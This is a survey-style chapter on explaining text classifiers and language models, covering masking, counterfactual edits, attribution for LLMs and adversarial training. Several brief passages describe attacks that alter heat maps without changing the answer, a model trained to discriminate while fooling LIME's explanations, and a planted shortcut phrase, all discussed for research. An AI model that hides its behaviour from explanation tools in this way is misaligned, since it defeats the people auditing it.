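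A text classifier can give unexpected answers when words in its input are masked. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) describes a classifier that gave the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. The researchers ranked the words by integrated gradients and replaced them, starting with the most important, with a token that stands for unknown words. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability to 71.7%. Replacing "The" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8%, although the only word left was "words". Masking also moved the network's internal representations of reviews away from those of ordinary reviews, and in short reviews two masked words were enough to cause this.

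For some tasks, removing words should rarely change the answer. A harmless comment, for example, seldom becomes toxic when it loses a few words. Crothers and colleagues also tested toxic-comment classifiers on data in which about 91% of the comments were harmless. One classifier, based on RoBERTa, kept its answer on 86% of the texts however many words they masked. Another, based on BERT and about equally accurate, did so on only 9%. RoBERTa's heat maps would therefore score much worse than BERT's, whatever their quality, on tests that count how many words must be removed before the answer changes.

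*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduces input reduction, a method that repeatedly removes the least important word from the input for as long as the model's answer stays the same. If importance scores measure what they seem to measure, the remaining words should be the ones that justify the answer. In one example, a model was given a passage about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with 78% confidence. When input reduction cut the question down to "did", the model gave the same answer with 91% confidence.

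Across questions about passages, questions about pictures, and pairs of sentences, the reduced texts averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. People's accuracy on the questions about passages fell from 81% to 32% when they saw the reduced version. On most tasks, people showed little preference between a reduced text and one cut to the same length by removing words at random.

The heat maps also changed abruptly between steps. In a question about a company that had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the program removed a single word that supposedly mattered little.

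Feng and colleagues blame the models more than the heat maps. When asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, a model treated "Broncos" as the least important word, although the question doesn't identify the team without it. If they are right, a low score for "Broncos" accurately shows that the model makes little use of the word. That seems right for the first word removed, but after several removals it is harder to tell whether the model makes no use of most of the question or is overconfident about input unlike its training data. Feng and colleagues then trained the models to be uncertain about reduced texts. For questions about passages, the average reduced length rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words with no loss of accuracy, so overconfidence was at least part of the reason the reduced questions had been so short.

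Image classifiers behave in much the same way. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, removed all but 5% of the pixels from CIFAR-10 images, keeping those that most supported a network's answer. The networks were slightly more confident on these reduced images than on the full ones. One network classified 94.8% of its reduced images correctly, but a second network of the same design classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Much of the information in the remaining pixels was therefore specific to the first network.

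Blacking out part of an image also adds black shapes that can mislead a model. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares in photographs, and a standard network began classifying the photographs as crossword puzzles, jigsaw puzzles and mazes. When they ran LIME with eight different fill colours for the missing squares, the explanations agreed with one another barely more than random ones did. Vision transformers did much better because they process an image as a set of patches, so the researchers could leave patches out altogether.

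Jain and colleagues remark that words, unlike objects in a picture, are easy to remove, and it is true that nothing has to fill the space. But when a word is deleted, the remaining words normally close up into a different sentence, which may be ungrammatical or mean something else. In their transformer, each image patch was tagged with its position, so leaving one out left a gap.

### Filling the gaps

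A language model can fill the gap left by a removed word with a likely replacement, so that the altered sentence still reads naturally. An earlier method called input marginalisation uses BERT to suggest replacements, runs the classifier on each resulting sentence and averages the outputs, weighted by the probability BERT assigns to each suggestion. The word's importance is the difference between this average and the classifier's output for the original sentence. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that this works better than deleting the word.

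Part of the reason is arithmetic. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979. The average then consists almost entirely of the original sentence:

importance = f(original) − [0.979 × f(original) + 0.021 × f(alternatives)] = 0.021 × [f(original) − f(alternatives)]

Measured in probabilities, "stepping" can therefore never score more than 0.021, however heavily the classifier relies on it. The method compares log-odds, but the effect is similar. Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's last layer random weights three times, and the score stayed near zero each time. BERT guessed the missing word correctly between 49% and 65% of the time, depending on the data, so this problem affects a large share of words.

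Earlier evidence for input marginalisation came from a test biased in its favour, because both used BERT to choose replacement words. The test replaced the highest-scoring words and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. When Pham and colleagues deleted the words instead, input marginalisation went from best to worst of four methods, and leave-one-out came first. The two methods differed little in tests that retrained the classifier on the altered texts.

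Filling the gaps left by deleted words with BERT's top suggestion made LIME slightly but consistently better at finding the words a retrained classifier needed. It did not bring LIME's highlights closer to the ones people had chosen. Gap-filling had more to correct in LIME's samples than in texts missing a single word. Deleting half the words, as LIME does, reduced the classifiers' accuracy by 16 to 26 percentage points, while deleting one word reduced it by only 1 to 5.

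Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the gaps alone and correct the model's output. They start from the observation that gaps often push a model towards one particular answer. Blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan, for example, could change a network's answer from "tumor" to "healthy" with the tumour still in view. They measure this by comparing how often the model gives each answer on intact inputs (p) and on inputs with gaps (q):

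bias = Σ q × ln(q / p)

If a model gives each of two answers half the time on intact inputs, but gives one of them 90% of the time on inputs with parts removed, the bias is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37. It would be 0 if the frequencies matched. The correction replaces the model's scores z with Wz + b, where the matrix W and the constant b are trained to reproduce the model's answers on the intact inputs.

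This correction reduced the bias for images, tables and medical exam questions, the last with a version of Llama 3.1. It takes little compute and works without access to the model's weights. It depends only on the scores, so it can remove a general bias towards one answer but cannot correct a misreading of a particular broken sentence. It also suits a short list of possible answers better than free text. With 128,000 possible next tokens, W would have over 16 billion entries, though the researchers suggest a simpler version for such cases.

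### Attacks on heat maps over words

An attack can alter the heat map of an image without visibly changing the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that many networks are made up of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece but can jump at the border between them. A tiny change to the image can cross such borders, barely affecting the output but greatly changing a heat map based on the gradient. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends these attacks to CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and steers its heat maps towards chosen regions.

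With text, attackers have to make visible changes and hope the meaning stays the same. Ivankay and colleagues' program first masks each word in turn and measures how much the heat map changes. It then goes through the words, starting with those that changed the map most, and tries up to 15 synonyms for each. It keeps the synonym that changes the map most without changing the classifier's answer. They tested the program on five text datasets, six types of network and three kinds of heat map. Two kinds use gradients, and the third shows attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly a network draws on each token when it processes another.

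The correlation between the scores before and after the attack measures its effect, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. In one film review, the attack changed "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage", and the correlation fell to 0.18. In the news report with Rumsfeld and Clinton, it fell to −0.07, while the classifier's confidence in "world news" only fell from 99% to 97%. The attack beat random synonym swaps on every data set, network and method. Even a fixed list of substitutions, which needed no access to the model during the attack, lowered the correlations.

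Atmakuri and colleagues compared four kinds of change to 872 sentences from film reviews, using integrated gradients to explain a RoBERTa classifier. An attack counted as successful if the classifier's answer stayed the same but the heat map's cosine similarity to the original fell below a threshold.

| Change | Average number of words changed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% |
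| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Different form of the same word | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% |

The figure for misspellings probably overstates the weakness of the heat maps, because the attack misspelled the word with the highest score. If the classifier no longer recognises that word, its answer must depend on the others, and a faithful heat map should change. The deletion attack was harder because the program deleted the words with the lowest scores, and deleting just one of them succeeded only 7% of the time.

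Similar doubts apply to synonyms. Both groups assume that if a model gives the same answer to two texts with the same meaning, its reasons should also be the same. The sentiment classifier that treats the word "movie" as negative but not the word "film" is a counterexample. Swapping one word for the other in a review with plenty of praise wouldn't change the classifier's answer, but it would change a correct heat map. These attacks therefore show that heat maps are unstable and that a reader shouldn't generalise from one sentence to its paraphrase, but they are weaker evidence that any particular heat map is false.

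A more deliberate attack exploits these gaps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes work in which researchers trained a model to discriminate on real data but behave fairly on the unnatural inputs that LIME creates. LIME's explanations then falsely indicated that the model did not discriminate.

### Heat maps for large language models

Because a language model's response may run to hundreds of tokens, recent methods mostly hold the whole response fixed and ask how much less likely it becomes when parts of the prompt, the text the model is responding to, are missing. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, add up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the response tokens:

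F = Σ log p(response token | prompt, earlier response tokens)

The method computes F for the original prompt and again with the words under study replaced by the end-of-text token, then divides the difference among those words to give each a score. A word's score is positive if it made the response more likely and negative if it made the response less likely.

DeltaTrace divides the difference among the words by replacing the gradient with a secant slope, which is the actual change in output divided by the change in input. In the invented example, going from 0 to 2 changes the score by −4, so the secant slope is −2. Multiplying that slope by the distance of 2 gives the true change of −4, whereas the gradient gave +8. DeltaTrace calculates such a slope for each operation in the network and passes the slopes backwards from the response to the prompt, and the words' scores add up exactly to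 the measured difference. The division is partly a convention, because when two quantities inside the network multiply each other and both change, part of the effect belongs to neither alone. DeltaTrace splits that part equally between them.

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks, using the language model Qwen3-8B. In one test, they removed parts of the prompt in order of the scores each method gave them and tracked how quickly the response became unlikely. DeltaTrace did best on 10 of the 13 tasks. ReAgent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives, did worse than a plain perturbation method on 12. This fits the findings of Pham and colleagues, but it also fits their warning that deletion tests favour methods that delete.

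The other test is more convincing. The prompt contains a few inserted sentences with the requested facts, hidden among distractors, and a good heat map should mark those sentences. The right sentences are known in advance, as they are for few real questions, and a model that answers correctly must have got the facts from them. DeltaTrace recovered between 6 and 24 percentage points more of these sentences than FlashTrace, its closest competitor.

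*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) addresses the same weakness of the gradient by adding a term for curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. For f(e) = 4e − 3e², this term is −3e², and adding it to the first-order estimate gives the exact answer, −4 for the token at e = 2. The correction is only approximate for a language model, whose output is a more complicated function. HETA scored highest on all five faithfulness measures in one of its comparisons.

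Such rankings depend heavily on how the test works. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a popular kind of test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its heat map score. Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. Both methods rank the words identically, but the model's output stays closer to the original under the first simply because it keeps twice as many words on average. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words. With this correction, their own method did well on Llama and Mistral models at finding words whose removal changes the output, but no method was consistently best at finding words that are enough on their own to preserve it.

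The methods also have biases unrelated to the text. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) counted which tokens different methods ranked first and found that some methods favour certain positions in the input, or commas and full stops. The method that disagreed most with the others was also the most biased. A user with only one heat map could not detect this bias.

Several recent methods score units larger than words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests its heat maps by removing whole sentences from the prompt. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) scores each step of the reasoning a model writes before its answer by how much that step affects the probability of later ones. The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of steps. Text is usually still grammatical after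 a whole sentence is removed, so larger units probably make the deletion problem less severe. However, the explanations are coarser, because a sentence's score does not show whether the model responded to the sentence's content or to a single word such as "never".

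## Edited sentences as explanations

A heat map can score only the words already in a text. If a film review ends with "7/10", a heat map can mark the rating as important, but it cannot show what the classifier would have predicted if the rating had been lower. To find out, someone has to change the rating and run the classifier again. These counterfactual edits are the closest text equivalent to adversarial explanations for images.

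*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) defines the goal much as it is defined for counterfactual images, as finding the text closest to the original that gets the desired answer. The edited text should also be plausible, which researchers usually measure as fluency. These requirements conflict. A sentiment classifier will probably label the fluent review "Dreadful." negative, but replacing a page of praise with it explains nothing. Changing a single letter is a much smaller edit, but it may produce something like "mooP", which is just as uninformative.

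### Counterfactual edits and adversarial examples

Like an edited sentence used as an explanation, an adversarial example changes a classifier's answer through a small alteration, and researchers disagree about what separates the two. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives an example that is hard to classify as one or the other. A review praises a film's characters and its "outstanding acting abilities", calls it fun, and ends with "7/10". The classifier labels the review positive. Changing only "7/10" to "4/10" makes the classifier label it negative.

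Ross and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual edits by the true label. An adversarial example does not change the true label, so the model's new answer is wrong, while the new answer to a counterfactual edit may be right or wrong. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal version of this view, in which adversarial examples are the counterfactuals that the model misclassifies. Whether the edited film review is an adversarial example depends on what the label means. If "positive" describes the prose, the review is still positive and the edit is adversarial, but if it describes the reviewer's rating, 4/10 is arguably negative and the classifier is now right.

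Adversarial examples can be plausible, although another view is that they need not be, unlike counterfactual edits. A rating of 4/10 after so much praise is odd, but it is grammatical and could be a typing error. In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) used LIME to find the words that most influenced a hate speech classifier, then had a language model write new texts around those words. Annotators gave these texts a naturalness score of 67%, compared with 27% for texts altered by a word-level version of HotFlip, the swapping method of Ebrahimi and colleagues. Both kinds of text fooled the classifier 30% of the time.

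Altmeyer and colleagues count a change as adversarial if no input number moves by more than a small limit ε. This works for pixels but not for tokens, which are discrete and can't change by a small amount. The rating, for example, is a tiny part of the review, but anyone who reads to the end will notice it.

The remaining account distinguishes attacks from explanations by their purpose. McAleese and Keane describe attacks as tests of robustness that make changes people should not notice, and explanations as changes people should notice and understand. On this view, the same edit is an attack if someone uses it to deceive a classifier and an explanation if a developer learns from it. This account seems the most useful for the film review. The edit is informative because the new answer is hard to defend, which suggests that the number at the end can outweigh a whole paragraph of praise.

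### How MiCE edits a text

Ross and colleagues built the MiCE method to answer questions of the form "why this answer and not that one?" They give the example "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", to which the answer is "the drawer". The answer isn't "on the bed" because the pillow case is not in use, and it isn't "in the laundry hamper" because the pillow case is clean. An ordinary heat map for "the drawer" shows the same scores whichever alternative someone asks about.

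MiCE uses two networks. The predictor is the classifier under study, and the editor is T5, a language model trained to fill gaps in text. The first stage fine-tunes the editor on the predictor's training data. For each text, the program computes the gradient of the label's score with respect to each token's embedding and sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries. It masks the 20% to 55% of tokens with the largest sums and writes the label in front of the text. The editor learns to restore the masked words, and because these are the words most closely tied to the label, it learns which words go with which label. The label can be the true one or the predictor's output, so the method also works without labelled data.

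The second stage produces the explanation:

1. Write the desired label in front of the text, in place of the original one.
2. Mask a share of the tokens, again choosing those with the largest gradients, and have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways.
3. Run the predictor on all 15 versions. If one of them gets the desired label, try masking less, and otherwise try masking more. The program tries four shares between 0% and 55%.
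4. If no version has worked, keep the three that came closest and repeat the process from there, for at most three rounds.

Each round after the first runs the editor and the predictor 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 times each. A 230-token film review took about 15 seconds.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews, newsgroup posts on six topics, and multiple-choice questions about a passage. The predictors were RoBERTa networks with accuracies between 84% and 96%. To measure fluency, they masked each word in turn, had T5 predict it, and divided T5's average loss on the edited text by its average loss on the original. A value of 1 means the edited text is as predictable as the original.

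| Task | Answers changed | Words changed | Words changed with random masking | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17.3% | 25.7% | 0.981 |
| Newsgroup posts | 99.2% | 26.1% | 37.8% | 0.968 |
| Questions about a passage | 91.5% | 33.1% | 44.0% | 0.981 |

The success rate is high partly because the search continues until the answer changes or the rounds run out. The fluency figures may also overstate how fluent the edits are, because T5 both generated the edits and scored them. Similarly, in the early evidence for input marginalisation, BERT was used both to choose the replacement words and to test them.

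The size of the edits is a bigger concern. Changing 17% of a 230-token review means changing about 40 tokens, and a reader can't tell which of them mattered. In one review, the program changed "enjoy" to "safely skip", which makes sense, but it also replaced a mention of the actor William Holden with Shakespeare and a hill with a soap opera. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of an edit might have been enough to change the answer, and that the search took too much computation to rule this out.

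People edited 76 film reviews to reverse their true sentiment. MiCE's edits to the same reviews were similar in size (17.9% of the words, compared with 14.9% for people), but MiCE altered only about 30% of the words that people had altered. This low overlap isn't necessarily a fault, because MiCE is designed to change the predictor's answer, whereas the people were changing what the review meant.

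### Finding shortcuts with many edits

To test whether the edit from "7/10" to "4/10" reflects a general rule, Ross and colleagues took the 902 film review edits that changed at most 5% of the words and identified which words MiCE removed or inserted more often than their frequency would predict. The words it removed most disproportionately were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" when the goal was a negative answer, and "4/10" when the goal was a positive one, so the predictor probably relies heavily on ratings.

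In another test, they planted a shortcut by adding the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer in 10% of the training data for the questions about a passage. The resulting predictor was 84% accurate, the same as the normal one, so accuracy could not reveal the problem. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained the phrase. If edits are independent, a developer who reads ten has an 85% chance of seeing it at least once. A heat map could not have exposed the shortcut in these cases, because the phrase was not in the original text.

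### A comparison of five methods

McAleese and Keane compared five editing methods on BERT classifiers, using 1,000 texts from each of two tasks: labeling the sentiment of short sentences from film reviews, and deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They did not test MiCE. The most similar method they tested was CLOSS, which uses a language model to suggest plausible replacement words and the classifier's gradients to choose among them. Polyjuice uses a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of original and edited sentences. FIZLE, introduced in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), prompts a large language model, here GPT-4 Turbo, to make the edit. Its guided version first prompts the model to identify the important words.

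They measured fluency as perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability that GPT-2 gives each token. A perplexity of 100 means that GPT-2's uncertainty was, on average, the same as for a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more fluent text. Similarity is 1 minus the edit distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Method | Sentiment: answers changed | Similarity | Perplexity | Questions: answers changed | Similarity | Perplexity |
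|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, simple | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

Gradient-based methods changed the classifier's answer more often on the question task, while methods that have a language model write the edit produced more fluent text on both tasks. McAleese and Keane attribute FIZLE's failures on the question task to its lack of access to the classifier's gradients. That is plausible, but the failures may also point to a problem with the classifier. GPT-4 Turbo presumably changed the sentence so that it no longer answered the question, or so that it now did. If the classifier's answer stayed the same, the classifier may not have been checking for an answer at all. Human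 labels for the edited texts would be needed to determine whether the edits or the classifier were at fault.

### Editors built on large language models

A language model can also revise its edits based on how the classifier labels them. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) introduces a program called iFlip, in which a language model writes an edit and the classifier labels the result. If the classifier gives the desired label, the program stops. Otherwise the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the most important words according to a heat map, or the language model's written critique of its own edit.

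The researchers tested three language models on film reviews, news reports on four topics, and sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other. The table shows the results for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, with a BERT classifier and written critiques. Similarity is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two texts.

| Texts | Answers changed, FIZLE | Answers changed, iFlip | Similarity, FIZLE | Similarity, iFlip |
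|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4% | 99.6% | 0.868 | 0.895 |
| News reports | 41.6% | 90.0% | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| Sentence pairs, first sentence edited | 40.2% | 56.6% | 0.903 | 0.821 |
| Sentence pairs, second sentence edited | 53.4% | 68.0% | 0.929 | 0.861 |

Some of this gain comes from having more attempts. A method that succeeds 41.6% of the time would succeed at least once in six independent attempts 96% of the time. Wang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that revises its edits repeatedly without feedback, which changed the answer for 63.6% of the news reports. Checking each attempt against the classifier seems to help a lot. The content of the feedback matters less. On the news reports, iFlip succeeded 89.0% of the time when the language model received only the classifier's confidence, and 85% to 86% when it received a list of important words.

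The news edits were also much less similar to the originals. This is hard to avoid, because turning a sports report into a business report means changing its subject, but such a large change gives little evidence of which features the classifier uses. Three people rated edits of ten news reports and preferred iFlip's to those of two other methods. The sample is very small, and such ratings measure whether an explanation is plausible.

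### The classifier's rule and the editor's associations

An edit that changes the classifier's answer shows that the classifier treats the two texts differently, but not which changes mattered. A language model asked to rewrite a positive review as a negative one will change whatever it associates with negative reviews, and the classifier may respond to only one of those changes. Diffusion models cause the same problem with images.

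The editor also limits what an explanation can reveal. For example, a language model might edit reviews to explain the sentiment classifier that counted "movie" against a review and "film" in its favour. It is unlikely to replace "film" with "movie" to make a review negative, because people wouldn't read that swap as negative. It would replace "good" with "bad" instead. The classifier's answer would change, and a reader would wrongly conclude that its rule was sensible.

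MiCE is less exposed to this problem because it uses the classifier's gradient to decide which words to replace, whereas Polyjuice uses the classifier only to filter finished sentences (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021). But the editor generates the new words, and it was trained on the same labelled reviews as the predictor. It would probably insert low ratings into negative reviews whichever classifier it was working with. When Ross and colleagues withheld the labels from the editor in both stages, the edits to film reviews grew from 17.3% to 36.9% of the words, so MiCE's edits evidently depend heavily on associations the editor learned from the labels.

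The counts of ratings and of the planted phrase are therefore weaker evidence than they look. A good control would run the same editor against a predictor without the shortcut and count how often the ratings or the phrase still appear, but Ross and colleagues do not report one. The review in which only the rating changed doesn't have this problem, because no other edit could have changed the answer.

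In a longer edit, undoing the changes one at a time can show which were necessary. A change was necessary if undoing it restores the original answer, and an edit with ten changes needs only ten more runs of the classifier. This check fails when either of two changes would have been enough, since undoing one leaves the other in place. Testing every combination of the ten changes solves this problem but takes 1,024 runs, which is practical for a small classifier.

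### Models that edit texts to explain their own answers

When the same language model gives the answer and writes the edit, its edits might be expected to match the rule it classifies by. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 70B. In the paper's example, a model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. A doctor asks what would have to be different, and the model replies that it would have predicted a low risk at 110, which is useful only if it is true.

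With ordinary text, nobody can find the smallest edit that would have changed a model's answer, because there are too many possible texts. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using small tables of data and writing each row as a sentence. The models had to use two to four features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each data set contained every combination of the permitted values, for a total of 1,600 to 1,936 per set. The researchers asked each model about every combination, so they knew exactly where its answers changed.

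They measured the size of an edit with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. The housing data has four features, and bedrooms range from 1 to 5, so adding one bedroom gives a distance of ¼ ÷ 4 = 0.0625. The excess distance is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the smallest edit that would have changed its answer.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models made edits that nearly always changed their answers but were much larger than necessary. All of o3's edits changed its answer, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. Asked what would make a house cost more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. This edit does change the answer, but readers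 learn almost nothing from it about the model's rule. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the edits were the smallest possible.

When asked for the smallest edit that would change their answer, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the share of edits that changed the model's answer fell from 97% to 36% on average. The share of edits that were the smallest possible rose to 14.9% across the three tasks, and no model exceeded 32% on any of them.

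Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed edits failed every time, so the failures were not simply due to unstable answers. Poor arithmetic could not explain all the failures either, because the models trained to reason at length picked the closest of four houses at least 98% of the time. The models seemed to make no attempt to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of written reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model discussed the decision as if some other system had made it. Explicitly telling the model to predict its own answers barely helped, raising the success rate on the housing data from 21.4% to 23.3%.

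Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, used real text and reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model labelled a text, edited it minimally so that the label would change, and then labelled the edited text separately. The last step must be separate because a model that can see its first answer may be influenced by it. For this reason, *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) measures success both with and without the earlier exchange.

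Success depended strongly on model size. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model changed its own answer 3% of the time and the largest 82%, compared with 17% and 94% for Qwen. On the sentence pairs, success rose from 22% to 87% for Llama and from 53% to 94% for Qwen. Averaged over all settings, success rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The largest Llama and Qwen models made fairly small edits to film reviews, with normalised edit distances of 0.12 and 0.22 respectively.

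Kalyvas and colleagues also checked whether the models edited the passages that people had marked as evidence for the label. In film reviews, about 44% of the largest Llama model's changes fell inside these passages, as did 54% of the largest Qwen model's. Asking the models to list the important words first usually raised this share, but it had no consistent effect on whether the edits worked. Compared with the basic instructions, success rose in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task and fell in nine. So this prompt can make explanations look more sensible to people without making them more accurate.

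The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Kalyvas and colleagues call an edit faithful if it changes the model's answer, and the models in Mayne and colleagues' study also met that standard when they weren't asked for the smallest change. For real reviews, the smallest edit that would change the answer is unknown, so the edits may have been much larger than necessary. Both sets of results fit the idea that large models can write a typical example of either label but cannot predict the point at which their own answers change. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance on their task.

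A program like iFlip could run the model again on each proposed edit, discard those that fail, and then undo unnecessary changes. A developer would then have an edit with a verified effect, whichever model proposed it, and would not need to rely on the model's ability to predict its own behavior.

### Does robust training make text explanations easier to read?

Image classifiers gave readable explanations without any editor once they were robust. If the same were true of text classifiers, the problem of the editor's own associations would largely disappear. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) argues that readable gradients are a general property of highly robust image networks, and not just a side effect of adversarial training. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers a mathematical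 reason why adversarial training produces them. Suppose an attacker may change each input number by at most ε. For small changes,

worst-case loss ≈ loss + ε × Σ |∂loss / ∂x_j|

Adversarial training therefore acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients. Such penalties tend to push many of the gradients to zero, leaving only a few marked pixels in the map.

Adversarial training for text usually makes small changes to embeddings instead of pixels. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard change as r = ε × g / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient for all the embeddings in the text and ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The limit applies to the total size of the change, so the penalty becomes ε × ‖g‖. This penalty makes the gradients smaller but doesn't particularly tend to set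 entries to zero, so the argument about images does not carry over directly. Even if many entries were zero, the rest would be for individual numbers in an embedding, which mean nothing to a reader.

These changes also tend to end at points that correspond to no word. Sato and colleagues therefore allowed movement only in the directions of existing words:

r = Σ α_k × d_k

Here d_k is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the current word to word k, and the weight α_k determines how far to move in that direction. To save computation, the program considers only the ten nearest words. If the largest weight for "good" belongs to "bad", a person can read the change as replacing "good" with "bad". Sato and colleagues report that the classifiers performed at least as well as with the unrestricted method.

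Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, also steer the changes towards nearby words, and drop the smallest changes so that only a few words in a sentence change. In both methods, "interpretable" describes the changes used in training, which doesn't imply that the trained classifier is easier to explain. The altered embedding generally doesn't reach the new word's embedding, so putting that word into the sentence may have a different effect.

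Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, used LIME to explain trained sentiment classifiers. They deleted the words LIME ranked highest and averaged the drop in confidence over different numbers of deleted words. After adversarial training, the drop was larger for BERT on all three data sets and slightly larger for RoBERTa. They interpret a larger drop as a sign of a more faithful explanation, but this compares two different classifiers, and the robust one may simply react more strongly to missing words. Because the drops were much smaller overall for RoBERTa, they also suggest that it may be less interpretable, but the masking experiments of Crothers and colleagues make that doubtful.

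Other researchers have studied robustness and explanation together for text. *Attention Meets Perturbations* (2020) applies adversarial training to attention weights, and *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (2022) examines a model's explanations as well as its predictions. A more recent method, Altmeyer and colleagues' counterfactual training, aims to improve counterfactuals directly. It generates them while the network is learning and penalises the network when they differ from real examples of the desired class. It also uses the early, barely changed versions as adversarial examples. On average, the counterfactuals became about 16% more plausible by the main measure, and the networks became more robust. The experiments cover four artificial data sets, four tables of data such as credit records, and images of handwritten digits, but no text. The method also relies on small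 steps along the gradient.

A direct test would be to run the same search for edits on an ordinary and a robust version of one text classifier, then ask people to predict each version's answers from the edits. The search could not use a fluent editor such as MiCE, because it would produce readable sentences for either version. Yoo and Qi's deletion scores do not measure readability. Since even the more robust classifiers of Ebrahimi and colleagues were still easy to fool, a negative result might only show that text classifiers are not yet robust enough for the effect to appear.

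## Generating text that activates a chosen part of a model

An edited review shows how a classifier's answer depends on its input, but not what happens inside the classifier. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, and a neuron's number for a particular input is called its activation. Finding inputs that make a neuron highly active may help researchers work out what it detects. Feature visualization constructs an input that strongly activates a chosen part of a model, such as a neuron.

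*Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the usual procedure for images. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises a neuron's activation. Without constraints, this produces fine-grained, meaningless patterns similar to adversarial noise. Researchers therefore penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, shift or rotate the image slightly before each step, or use a generative model to keep the picture realistic. One neuron's picture seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When the program had to make several different pictures for this neuron, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. A photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour also activated the neuron.

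### First attempts with BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to do the same with text. To make small steps possible, they used a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which lets the input at each position be a weighted mixture of token embeddings. As they describe it, each token i has a score s_i, and its weight in the mixture is

weight = e^(s_i / T) / Σ e^(s_j / T)

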